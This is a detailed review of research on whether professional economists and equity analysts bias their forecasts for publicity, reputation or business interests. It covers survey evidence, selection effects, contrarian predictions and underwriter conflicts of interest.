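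This difference between the professions is plausible. Analysts can learn about a company from its managers, customers and competitors, and those who cover fewer industries have more time to do so. Economists mostly work from the same official statistics. Mitchell and Pearce consider it almost certain that the forecasters in their panel had access to the same macroeconomic information, so differences in their forecasts would have to come from their models, judgement and incentives.

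Part of the contrast, however, comes from when people publish. Analysts issue forecasts one after another and can take the existing consensus into account, while economists in a year-end survey submit their numbers at about the same time, before any of them can see the survey's average. This average is more accurate than most individual forecasts because private errors cancel, so a forecaster who lands far from it has probably drawn an unusually misleading signal. If a large panel of honest economists each gave their signals half the weight, a forecast that matched the consensus would have an expected squared error of 0.25, while one a full point away would have 1.25. Bold forecasts can thus be much less accurate than others even in a survey where nobody exaggerates. Lamont's finding that errors grew with experience is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because chance distance from the average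 should not grow with experience.

Comparing experienced analysts with newcomers also doesn't show which group is honest, since the newcomers may be herding or the experienced analysts may be exaggerating. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their private information more weight than its quality justified, which makes it doubtful that the profession as a whole herds. Their result is compatible with Clement and Tse's if well-informed analysts make most of the bold forecasts and still overrate what they know. Chen and Jiang also found that analysts overweighted private information more when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. An incentive to please companies would produce this asymmetry, but general overconfidence would not obviously do so.

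### Later panels of economists

Mitchell and Pearce estimated a version of Lamont's equation with *Wall Street Journal* forecasts from 1982 to 2002 and found the opposite effect, with economists moving closer to the consensus the longer they stayed in the survey. The panel forecast Treasury-bill and Treasury-bond rates and, from 1989, the yen–dollar exchange rate, each six months ahead. Someone with ten years in the survey would be only about 0.04 percentage points closer to the consensus on interest rates than a first-time respondent, and a little less than one yen closer on the exchange rate. The standard deviation of the interest-rate forecasts was between 0.3 and 0.6 points in most of the surveys, so the ten-year difference was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

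The panel did support Lamont on ownership. Economists whose firms were named after them made interest-rate forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the consensus, and exchange-rate forecasts about 1.7 yen further from it. For interest rates, the gap is roughly three to five times the effect of a decade's experience, and for the exchange rate it is about twice that effect.

Other studies have also found no evidence that economists grow bolder with experience. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted Lamont using data from the anonymous SPF. Mitchell and Pearce cite work by Pons-Novell that found no effect of experience in the Livingston survey, a long-running poll of US economists. Komaki and Yajima found no significant effect of experience on forecasts of the coming year's growth in any of four US and European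 surveys from 1999 to 2008. Two of these surveys were anonymous, and the other two, run by the firm Consensus Economics, attributed forecasts by name.

Komaki and Yajima suspect this is because most of the forecasts represent institutions. When a bank replaces its chief economist, it keeps its place in the survey, so AGE may count the bank's years even though the forecaster is new. They also describe a 2001 study in which Ashiya and Doi examined attributed Japanese forecasts and found that neither age nor industry affected forecasters' behaviour where people were likely to stay with the same employer, conditions very different from those of Lamont's founders.

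When Komaki and Yajima replaced AGE with each forecaster's average position relative to the others in the previous year, they found a significant effect in all four surveys. Optimists tended to remain optimists and pessimists to remain pessimists. Komaki and Yajima think that forecasters protect their reputations by staying consistent, much as Prendergast and Stole's older managers do. But an economist who sincerely relied on the same model every year would produce the same pattern.

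### Who stays in the sample

Any study that compares veterans with newcomers leaves out the people who quit or lost their jobs in between. This can create a link between experience and boldness even if no forecaster changes. Suppose half of all newcomers have private signals three times as precise as public information, the other half have signals a third as precise, and all of them report honestly. Their forecasts differ from the public view by an average of 0.69 in the first half and 0.40 in the second, or about 0.55 overall. If employers then dismiss the less able half, the group's average distance from the public view rises to 0.69 and its expected squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

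Part of Clement and Tse's experience effect could arise in this way, since employers do dismiss inaccurate analysts. Better information could similarly explain their other findings. Past accuracy, a large brokerage and a narrow range of industries all plausibly indicate better information, and better-informed analysts would make bolder forecasts even without acting strategically. Hong and colleagues' evidence that employers punish young analysts for boldness is harder to explain through ability, but it is stronger evidence that analysts have an incentive to avoid boldness than that they respond to it.

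A tendency for abler economists to stay in the survey does not explain Lamont's results, because it would have made his veterans more accurate. If economists with extreme and mistaken forecasts left, he might instead have underestimated the veterans' boldness. Mitchell and Pearce consider this possibility for their own panel. The *Wall Street Journal* told them that it did not choose respondents by past performance, but economists with such forecasts might have left to avoid bad publicity.

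The Bank of Israel study *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?* (Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon, 2020) directly examined which forecasters stopped forecasting. It matched named forecasts of US consumer-price inflation, collected by Bloomberg between 1997 and 2017, with the forecasters' career histories, mostly from LinkedIn. Forecasters with larger errors over the previous five months were more likely to stop. Boldness had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that bold forecasters faced no penalty, because the estimate was imprecise and its sign was consistent with bolder forecasters leaving earlier. Bold forecasts were also often inaccurate (the correlation between the two measures was 0.57), which makes any separate effect of boldness hard to detect.

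Forecasters over 50 were also more likely to leave, at about two and a half times the rate of younger ones in the study's fullest model. Benchimol and colleagues take this to mean that older forecasters face a greater risk when they deviate from the consensus. However, their model does not estimate whether the effect of boldness differs by age, so it shows only that older forecasters left more often. Retirement is an obvious reason, and they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish it from dismissal or promotion.

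### Following one person over time

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by comparing each forecaster with her own earlier forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce did this by allowing each economist a separate average level of boldness. They still found the small move toward the consensus, so the departure of habitually bold people does not explain it. But the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. Few economists changed industry during the survey, so it was hard to separate the effect of a type of employer from the character of the people who worked there.

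Even when one person's boldness changes over a career, the change need not be strategic, because forecasters learn how good their information is. Benchimol and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which public and private information are equally precise, but newcomers misjudge their own. In one example, a pessimist at first believes her signal is half as precise as it really is, so she gives it a weight of 0.33. An optimist believes hers is twice as precise as it really is and gives it 0.67. With experience, both approach the correct weight of 0.50, so the pessimist becomes bolder, the optimist becomes more cautious, and both become more accurate. Average boldness in a group containing both types could rise, fall or stay the same.

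Learning cannot explain why Lamont's economists became less accurate. Overconfidence could if it grew during their careers, perhaps because they remembered successes better than failures. There is evidence that forecasters misuse information without obvious strategic reasons. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to news. But a constant tendency to over-react would make newcomers and veterans equally bold. To explain Lamont's results for economists who founded firms, the tendency would have to strengthen around the time they founded them.

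If economists start firms when they become unusually sure of their own views, comparing the same person's forecasts before and after the move would show a jump in boldness that had nothing to do with publicity. There are also few such moves to study. Of the 33 economists who made at least twenty forecasts in Mitchell and Pearce's panel, only three moved from another employer to a firm bearing their own name. Two, Alan Lerner and Donald Straszheim, made no more than two forecasts after the move. The third, Arnold Moskowitz, left the brokerage Dean Witter and forecast from Moskowitz Capital for more than eight years. Most of the evidence that owners are bolder therefore comes from Lamont's 11 founders and from comparisons between different people.

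## Publicity and contrarian calls in published economic surveys

Lamont studied few founders, but publicity is worth more to some employers than to others throughout the forecasting business. Laster and colleagues tested whether this difference affects forecasts, using 1,197 predictions of the following year's US growth that 129 firms made in the December issues of the Blue Chip newsletter between 1976 and 1995. With help from the newsletter's editor, Robert Eggert, they sorted the firms into six types. They expected independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, to stray furthest from the consensus, and industrial corporations to stay closest to it.

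| Type of employer | Firms | Average distance from consensus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelers | 12 | 0.43 |
| Other (government agencies, insurers, trade associations and so on) | 17 | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |

The employer types at the two ends of the table were the ones they had predicted, and the differences between types hardly changed when they allowed for some years being harder to forecast than others. Employer type explained 10 percent of the variation in distance, so most of the variation was between years or between firms of the same type.

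Employer type explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. The publicity model implies this, since forecasters who want attention move to whichever side is less crowded. Better information is unlikely to explain the independents' boldness, because they also had the largest errors.

Only one of the 38 firms with long records was more accurate than the consensus, whose root mean squared error was 22 percent below the average firm's. Four firms beat the consensus between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods. Laster and colleagues treat the accuracy of the consensus as evidence for their model, in which forecasters give up accuracy for publicity and their distortions cancel out in the average. This evidence is weak, because averaging also removes the private errors of honest forecasters. In the earlier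 example with equal precisions, the average of many honest forecasts has a root mean squared error 29 percent below that of a single forecast. Laster and colleagues also cite a gap of 23 to 27 percent in the survey that became the SPF, which does not link forecasters' names to their forecasts.

Firms that could read the previous month's consensus still did not move closer to it, which is harder to explain. They may have been seeking publicity or been overconfident.

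### The same test in Japan

Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, objected that Laster and colleagues had tested only half of their theory. The theory predicts that forecasters whose employers reward publicity more will be less accurate as well as bolder. Ashiya tested both predictions on 26 years of Japanese growth forecasts, which 53 named institutions released each December for the current fiscal year and the next. Ashiya thought research institutes had the most to gain from publicity, while trading companies used forecasts only for internal planning.

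Research institutes made the boldest forecasts, and trading companies stayed closest to the consensus when forecasting the year ahead. Trading companies were also significantly more accurate at that horizon. Research institutes had the largest errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only seven research institutes in the panel, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Ashiya calls these results considerable support for the accuracy prediction, which is generous, since the result for the supposed publicity seekers is inconclusive.

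Ashiya expected publicity to matter mainly for year-ahead forecasts, because by December forecasters already know how the economy did in the first half of the current fiscal year and the press is more interested in the next one. The trading companies fit this, since they stood out only in year-ahead forecasts. The research institutes were the boldest for both years, a pattern that different forecasting methods would also produce.

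Ashiya had earlier proposed a rival signalling theory with Takero Doi, in which weak forecasters stay close to the average forecast and only those confident of their ability depart from it. If so, bold forecasts should have smaller errors. In the Japanese panel they had larger ones, and comparing forecasters within each industry did not reverse the relationship. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because in a simultaneous survey even honest forecasts tend to be less accurate the further they are from the average.

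### Forecasts that suit the employer

According to Ashiya's summary of Ito's 1990 study of the yen–dollar exchange rate, Japanese exporters expected a weaker yen than other forecasters did, and importers expected a stronger one. Each group predicted what would help its own business, since a weak yen makes exporters' foreign sales worth more in yen and a strong yen makes imports cheaper.

Prudence does not explain this well. An exporter that feared an expensive surprise would plan for a stronger yen than it expected, but Ito found the opposite. The remaining explanations are wishful thinking, pressure from employers who prefer good news, or some difference in what exporters and importers see of the currency market.

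Growth forecasts show no such pattern. Laster and colleagues found no consistent lean by industry. Ashiya found that research institutes were more optimistic than other forecasters, and that banks were less optimistic than the others about the coming year. Ashiya had expected the institutes to be more pessimistic, because banks, securities firms, insurers and trading companies all profit from a boom, while the institutes are fairly indifferent to it.

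Neither study is a strong test of Ito's idea. Exporters want a weak yen and importers a strong one, but hardly any employer wants a weak economy. Laster and colleagues also acknowledge that their industry categories do not sort firms by how much they gain from growth. If every employer encouraged optimism, the consensus would rise and a comparison between industries would not detect it. But the *Business Week* forecasts were too low on average, so they show no sign of such optimism.

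### How much weight forecasters give their own information

Marinovic and colleagues used those *Business Week* forecasts to estimate how far a typical forecaster departs from honesty. They fitted their model of mixed reputation and contest incentives to three quantities: how much growth varied from year to year, how much the forecasts varied, and how closely the two moved together. For each point that growth was above its long-run average, forecasts were about 0.27 points above theirs. In the model, this number is the weight on the private signal.

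The forecasts varied much more than such a loose connection with growth would justify. The model attributes the excess to noise in the private signals, with a variance about 6.5 times that of growth itself. An honest forecaster with such poor information would give it a weight of

1 / (1 + 6.5) ≈ 0.13

Forecasters therefore reacted about twice as strongly to their own information as they should have. An economist whose signal was three points above the public view would have published a figure 0.8 points above it, although her honest forecast was only 0.4 points above. In a pure contest with signals this noisy, forecasters would give their own signals a weight of 0.32. Marinovic and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters cared only about the contest.

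Exaggerating this much makes forecasts much less accurate. Expected squared error is lowest when a forecaster gives her signal the honest weight, and it rises equally on both sides of that weight. A forecaster who doubles the weight therefore has the same expected squared error as one who ignores her signal and publishes the long-run average every year. The raw figures are consistent with this, since the standard deviation of the forecast errors was 2.0 points, not much less than the 2.2 points for growth.

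The estimate depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes the public view was the same in all 33 years, although in some Decembers everyone could see a recession coming, so it can't separate overreaction to private information from overreaction to public news. The reported precision also assumes the 1,318 forecasts are independent, but those made in the same year share much of their error. Marinovic and colleagues add that if forecasters start from different beliefs about the economy, the estimate of exaggeration may be too high.

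They concede that overconfidence would fit the data equally well, and it need not be extreme. By their figures, an economist who sincerely believed her information was about 2.4 times as precise as it really was would publish exactly the same numbers as the strategic forecaster in their model.

Later studies disagree about which explanation is right. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too much weight to what only she knows and too little to what her rivals also know. Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, conclude that strategic incentives distort professional forecasts, and report no such bias in forecasts made without those incentives. In an earlier version, they describe the pattern as overreaction to idiosyncratic information and underreaction to common information. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, found that forecasters in the SPF overreact to public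 information too, which fits overconfidence but not a wish to stand out.

### Whether outliers know something

An exaggerated forecast can still be informative if it exaggerates good information. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, looked for such information in Bloomberg's surveys of economists before official data releases, covering 43 US indicators from 1997 to 2016. For each release, they took the difference between the mean and median forecasts. If nine economists forecast 2.0 and a tenth forecasts 3.0, the median is 2.0 and the mean is 2.1, so the positive gap of 0.1 shows that there is an outlier above the others.

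The gap between the mean and median forecasts helped to predict the "surprise", the amount by which the official figure differs from the median forecast. It would not have done so if outliers were only bidding for attention. The relationship was positive for 93 percent of the indicators and statistically significant at the 10 percent level for 72 percent. For GDP growth, each point of difference between mean and median was associated with a surprise of about 1.7 points in the same direction, so even the mean had moved too little toward the outliers.

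Félix and colleagues interpret this as strategic bias, and argue that forecasters normally stay near the median to protect their standing and break away when they think they know better. The results support the second part of that account more than the first. Honest economists with good private information would also produce informative outliers, and the median is unaffected by how extreme an outlier is. The results do count against the extreme version of the publicity model, in which all forecasters hold the same beliefs and a bold forecast contains no new information.

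The predictive power was also modest. When Félix and colleagues used only the gap to predict the direction of the surprise in the last quarter of their data, one version was right only 49 percent of the time. Accounting for how many economists followed each indicator raised this to about 54 percent. The relationship was weaker in continental Europe, Britain and Japan, where far fewer economists forecast each figure.

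The contrast with Blue Chip may be due to the forecast horizon. Bloomberg accepts forecasts until the business day before a release, and by then an economist who has followed the underlying data closely may really know more than her colleagues. Economists have much less of that kind of knowledge about growth over the whole of next year.

### Being right once and always being available

In the publicity model, a bold forecaster gains nothing unless the forecast comes true. Laster and colleagues also describe a way to get attention without being right, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis" after the rotating card file in which journalists kept telephone numbers. Decision-makers want to hear how good or bad things could get, as well as what is most likely. An economist who reliably gives the gloomy view becomes the person to call for it, whether or not the slump arrives. Félix and colleagues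 quote the forecaster Harry Dent, who presented his willingness to be wrong as courage in a CNBC broadcast in December 2016: "I am going to miss some things but I have the guts".

These two routes to publicity should look different in a forecaster's record. An economist who needs to be right has to choose an outcome with a reasonable chance of happening, and may be above the consensus one year and below it the next, while a permanent bear is below it every year. The Blue Chip results can't be used to distinguish the two, because the measure of distance from the consensus ignores direction, and bulls and bears cancel out in the averages for each type of employer. Komaki and Yajima's finding that optimists tend to remain optimists fits the Rolodex hypothesis, but they found the same persistence in anonymous surveys, where a forecast cannot bring anyone publicity.

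For forecasters who do need to be right, a famous success is a poor guide to ability. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and *Wall Street Journal* forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to what they see predict them often and are occasionally right.

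The earlier model of public and private information illustrates the size of this effect. If both precisions are 1 and growth counts as extreme when it is more than two points from the public view, growth will be extreme about 45 times in 1,000. In 1,000 forecasts, an honest forecaster will publish an extreme number about 5 times and be right about 3 times. A forecaster who publishes her raw signal will do so about 157 times and be right about 29 times. She makes about ten times as many correct extreme forecasts as the honest forecaster, but she also raises about 128 false alarms and has twice the expected squared error.

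The *Wall Street Journal* data, quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, showed the same pattern. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the experts who had won with contrarian forecasts were the worst forecasters over the long term. However, a critic on the website Daily Speculations pointed out that the small sample ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and questioned the unfamiliar measure of success.

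Denrell and Fang's bold forecasters are mistaken rather than strategic. Fang told *The New Yorker* that such people "tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*). But a prize for the best extreme call rewards strategic and overconfident forecasters alike. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on forecast evaluation, describes the limiting case, in which people check forecasts only after a catastrophe and the best strategy is always to predict one.

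The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected 82,361 predictions, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and scored them against what happened. Experts whom the media sought out did worse than their less visible colleagues. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues". Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who organize their thinking around one big idea, had worse records than "foxes", who draw on many. But he said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, much as Denrell and Fang's argument implies.

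Tetlock's experts made these predictions for a researcher, not for the media, so the famous ones had little reason to exaggerate for attention. His results therefore suggest that the media pick out people who are sincerely overconfident, or that fame makes people so. Tetlock did think that experts have an incentive to exaggerate. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he told Knowledge at Wharton that for an expert who wants media attention, "the right strategy is to be strident".

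### Unusual incentives or unusual people

The same kind of selection could explain the difference between employers. Perhaps economists with unusual models are more likely to become independent consultants, and then publish exactly what they believe. Clients who already get a near-consensus forecast from their bank have little reason to pay a consultant for another, so consultancies with distinctive views may also be more likely to survive. Publicity would then determine who is in the survey without distorting anyone's forecast.

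The Blue Chip results could also reflect honest disagreement. Economists who sincerely relied on unusual models would fall on both sides of the consensus, further from it than the planners at industrial corporations, and would be less accurate if their models were poor. Laster and colleagues accept that some differences of opinion are genuine, and note that the more forecasters disagree, the less they need to scatter deliberately to stand out.

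Mitchell and Pearce found in the *Wall Street Journal* panel that independent forecasters also made bolder predictions of interest rates and exchange rates than economists at financial institutions. As with growth, this compares different people, so selection could also explain the difference. They also cite a 2003 study by Pons-Novell, which found that the boldness of unemployment forecasts in the Livingston survey varied by the forecaster's industry. That survey's data do not name respondents, so a bold forecast there brings no publicity. At least part of the difference between employers must therefore come from the economists they hire or the models they use, unless firms sent the survey the same forecasts they had prepared for the public.

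## Equity analysts with and without a business interest

Equity analysts can be compared more closely than economists who work for different kinds of employer, because several analysts follow the same company at the same time and often only some of them work for a bank that sells its shares. If the analysts at those banks are regularly more favourable than the others, neither the company's prospects nor general enthusiasm for shares can explain the gap.

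### Three rewards for optimism

A company that sells shares to the public pays investment banks, called underwriters, to price the shares and find buyers. A bank's analysts help it win this business. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys of executives who took companies public in the 1990s. About 75 percent called the quality of the research department and the reputation of its analyst key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who brought in underwriting could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Morgan Stanley memo whose stated objective was a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

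Optimism also brings in trading commissions, because any client can act on a favourable report by buying the shares. An unfavourable report is useful mainly to clients who already own them, since few investors are willing to sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). A third reward is access to the company's managers, which an analyst can lose by writing an unfriendly report. Concern for reputation discourages optimism. Fund managers rank analysts each year in a poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and a high ranking raises an analyst's pay.

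Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts isolates the effect of banking business but does not measure the total bias, because commissions and access matter to every analyst who follows a company. Suppose every analyst adds five cents to her earnings forecast to keep her access to managers, and affiliated analysts add another three to please their bankers. The comparison reveals only the three cents. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a firm that does no banking business with a company today may hope to do some later, so the comparison may miss part of the three cents too.

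### Recommendations of newly listed shares

Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. An underwriter examines a company closely before the sale, so its analyst might give better advice than other analysts. If the banking relationship biases the analyst, however, the advice should be worse. Michaely and Womack collected 214 "buy" recommendations from the first year after listing and compared the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

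| | By the lead underwriter's analyst | By other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average excess return, 30 trading days before | −1.6% | 4.1% |
| Average excess return, three days around the recommendation | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Average excess return, following year | −5.3% | 13.1% |

The gap of 18.4 percentage points over the following year is statistically significant, and 15.5 points remain after Michaely and Womack allow for company size, industry and time since listing. Investors may have trusted underwriters' recommendations a little less from the start, but the difference in the three-day reaction could be chance, and it was far smaller than the gap over the following year. The gap was wider still between companies that only one kind of analyst recommended. Over the two years after listing, the 63 companies that only their own underwriter recommended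 did 18 points worse than similar companies on average, while the 44 that only other analysts recommended did 45 points better.

Differences in skill between banks cannot account for this. At 12 of the 14 leading underwriters, the analysts' recommendations did better for companies that other banks had taken public than for companies their own bank had. If the relationship made no difference, 12 or more of the 14 would show this pattern less than 1 percent of the time.

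Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which looks like an attempt to prop up a client's price but could also be an honest mistake. An analyst who sincerely thought the shares were worth $18 at the sale will find them a bargain at $14. Michaely and Womack also consider the "inside view", a habit of judging one's own project by its particulars while ignoring how similar projects usually turn out. They asked 26 finance professionals whether strategy or the honest enthusiasm of the winning bank better explained the results. Twenty-three chose strategy, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are some evidence of strategy because they went against the bankers' own interest. But the professionals were giving their impressions of other people's motives, and the questionnaire did not offer the inside view as a separate choice.

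### Estimates that take longer to check

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared several kinds of output from analysts with and without an underwriting relationship. They started from 2,400 share sales between 1989 and 1994 by companies already listed on a stock market. Where the data allowed, they paired the last forecast that the lead underwriter's analyst made before the sale with the forecast closest in date from an unaffiliated analyst of the same company.

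| | Pairs | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Five-year earnings growth rate | 467 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Recommendation (1 is "strong buy", 5 is "strong sell") | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

Lead underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts made similar forecasts of near-term earnings, but the underwriters' analysts forecast slightly faster long-term growth and gave much more favorable recommendations. They rated 47 percent of the companies a "strong buy", compared with 37 percent for unaffiliated analysts, and fewer than 1 percent a "sell" or "strong sell", compared with almost 6 percent.

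Readers can check an earnings forecast within a year or two, but a growth forecast takes five years to check, and a recommendation often has no stated horizon. Lin and McNichols suggest that optimism does an analyst less harm where readers are less able to detect it. In the earlier formula, where a forecaster with a partisan incentive adds b/2c to her honest forecast, this means a smaller c. However, the same pattern would appear if analysts sincerely agreed about next year but disagreed about the more distant future, and companies hired the bank whose analyst was most optimistic about the long term.

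The agreement on near-term earnings does not hold everywhere. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about clients than about other companies, in both their earnings forecasts and their recommendations. Differences between the companies may contribute to this gap.

Investors seem to have corrected for some of the bias. In the year after a share sale, a "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst was followed by a three-day return 2.2 percentage points worse than a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst, as though investors read it as "sell". They reacted about equally to both groups' "buy" and "strong buy" ratings. Lin and McNichols argue that investors would have discounted all the underwriters' analysts' ratings if those analysts were simply more enthusiastic, so they take the result as a sign that affiliated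 analysts deliberately avoid saying "sell".

Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in returns after the first few days. Differences in study design could explain this. Lin and McNichols compared ratings of the same set of companies, so their test would largely miss a tendency to recommend worse companies. They also stopped measuring returns once an analyst changed or dropped a rating. Finally, their companies were already publicly traded, so investors had more information than an underwriter's opinion.

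### Optimism and promotion

If analysts lean toward optimism because it benefits them, the more optimistic ones should have better careers. Hong and Kubik tested this with the I/B/E/S records of 12,336 analysts from 1983 to 2000. They classed the ten brokerages with the most winners in the *Institutional Investor* poll as high-status, and counted a move to one of these as a step up and a move away as a step down. Over three years, they compared each analyst's accuracy with that of others who followed the same companies, and measured her optimism by the share of her forecasts above the consensus.

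The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62 percent more likely than others to move down and about half as likely to move up. But compared with equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 38 percent less likely to move down and 90 percent more likely to move up. Their chance of moving up was about 5 percent a year, rather than about 2.7 percent. The most pessimistic tenth suffered no significant penalty.

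Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when an analyst's employer had underwritten shares in companies she covered. High optimism lowered her annual chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points if she covered no such companies, and by about three points more than that if they made up 5 percent of her list. Poor accuracy raised the chance by about six points with no such companies on her list, but by only about four at 5 percent.

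The late-1990s boom had a similar effect. From 1996 to 2000, optimism's protection against moving down grew from about two points to about four, while the penalty for poor accuracy fell from 8.1 points to 4.6. These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The underwriting effects and the smaller accuracy penalty are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the larger reward for optimism is not significant even at that level.

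Hong and Kubik's results are evidence that analysts had an incentive to publish optimistic forecasts, but they do not show that analysts misreported their beliefs in response. If employers promote sincerely optimistic analysts, the leading brokerages will fill up with them, and forecasts from those brokerages will lean upward even if every analyst publishes what she believes.

### Trading volume as a separate motive

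The optimists who moved up came from lower-status brokerages, few of which did much underwriting. Hong and Kubik infer that employers value analysts who can promote shares in general, which would bring in commissions. Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019), in *Broker Trading Volume*, examined this motive directly, using daily figures for how much of the trading in large US companies' shares went through each of 18 brokerages from 2011 to 2015. By then, regulation had weakened the link between analysts' pay and banking deals.

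Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised a brokerage's share of trading around the forecast by 1.1 percent of its average level. An equivalent improvement in the forecast's accuracy raised that share by 1.3 percent, and an equivalent improvement in the analyst's accuracy the year before raised it by 2.2 percent. Clients therefore rewarded accuracy at least as much as optimism, but raising a forecast takes an analyst much less effort than making it more accurate.

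When analysts changed employers, the trading volume they generated tended to move with them, which suggests it depended on the analyst and not just on the brokerage's sales staff. Analysts who generated less volume were more likely to move to a smaller or lower-status brokerage the next year.

The best evidence that analysts' optimism was strategic is that those whose optimistic forecasts had brought in more trading became more optimistic the following year, while those whose optimism had brought in less became less optimistic. Lehmer and colleagues found no such adjustment in accuracy. A sincere optimist has no reason to respond to trading volume this way, although excitement about a company could increase trading one year and make its analysts sincerely more optimistic the next. Lehmer and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove that a conflict of interest influenced an analyst.

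### Forecasts that a company can beat

Analysts can sometimes please managers with a low forecast, because managers want announced earnings to exceed what analysts predicted. Earnings forecasts often start too high and then fall, a pattern researchers call a "walk-down". The usual explanation is that analysts are lowering them to a level the company can beat. Suppose a company will earn $2.00 per share, and its analysts forecast $2.20 in January, $2.06 in July and $1.98 just before the announcement. Because the partisan incentive has changed direction during the year, a study that measures bias at a single date can find optimism, pessimism or no bias. For the same reason, Lin and McNichols's finding that the two groups agreed on near-term earnings does not show that either group was honest.

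Wanting a company to beat her forecast can make an analyst reluctant to raise it when good news arrives late in the quarter. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies' current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* (2019) describes a study of how analysts handle such news, in which Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan used the forecasts of about 9,000 analysts over 71 quarters. The likelihood of a cut in the current quarter's earnings forecast was about 19.5 percent, against 13 percent for an increase. For price targets (forecasts of the share price) and forecasts of later earnings, increases were more common than cuts, at 11.2 against 9.3 percent.

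When an analyst raised her price target but left her earnings forecast for the current quarter unchanged, the company was up to 4.2 percent more likely to beat that forecast. In a sample of reports to clients, analysts explicitly predicted that companies would beat or miss forecasts the analysts were leaving unchanged. Predictions of a beat outnumbered predictions of a miss by about 30 percent.

Honest error cannot easily explain this, because an analyst who expects a company to beat her forecast evidently believes earnings will be higher than the figure she published. Some of these remarks may only mean that a surprise is more likely to be good than bad, but even then her expectation given what she knows should be above the published figure. Berger and colleagues infer that the analysts want to please managers without misleading paying clients. That motive fits earlier surveys in which analysts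 reported more pressure from companies to lower their earnings forecasts than to raise them.

### The same drift at the Federal Reserve

Researchers have often treated the walk-down itself as evidence of strategic bias. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2018), in *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias*, challenged this by looking for a walk-down among forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have no company managers to please and strong reasons to be accurate. These forecasters' predictions of US economic growth also drifted downward. The drift remained after Patatoukas and colleagues removed corporate profits from the measure of output, so it did not simply mirror falling forecasts of company earnings.

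Their explanation is that downturns are steeper than upturns and harder to forecast. Suppose growth is 3 percent in nine years out of ten and −2 percent in the tenth. Forecasters publish 3 percent every January and cut it to −2 only when a recession becomes visible. Their January forecasts then average 3.0 percent and their December forecasts 2.5, although nobody has gained from the early optimism. A 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper, quoted by BNP Paribas, found that both private and public forecasters failed to capture the onset of recessions in time.

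The January figure is still not strictly an honest forecast, because the conditional expectation is 2.5 percent. A forecaster who expected to lower her number later would lower it now. A persistent drift therefore suggests that forecasters publish the most likely outcome instead of the average one, or that they underrate the chance of a recession. It could also mean that the years studied had worse recessions than anyone could reasonably have expected. All three explanations are possible even if forecasters gain nothing from optimism.

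The published version, *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs* (2023), draws on the SPF and the Greenbook, the projections Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. The SPF is a weaker comparison because its respondents mostly work for private employers and Gemmi and Valchev conclude that strategic incentives distort such surveys. But the incentive they describe, to differ from rivals, pushes some forecasts up and others down, so it would not make them all drift downward.

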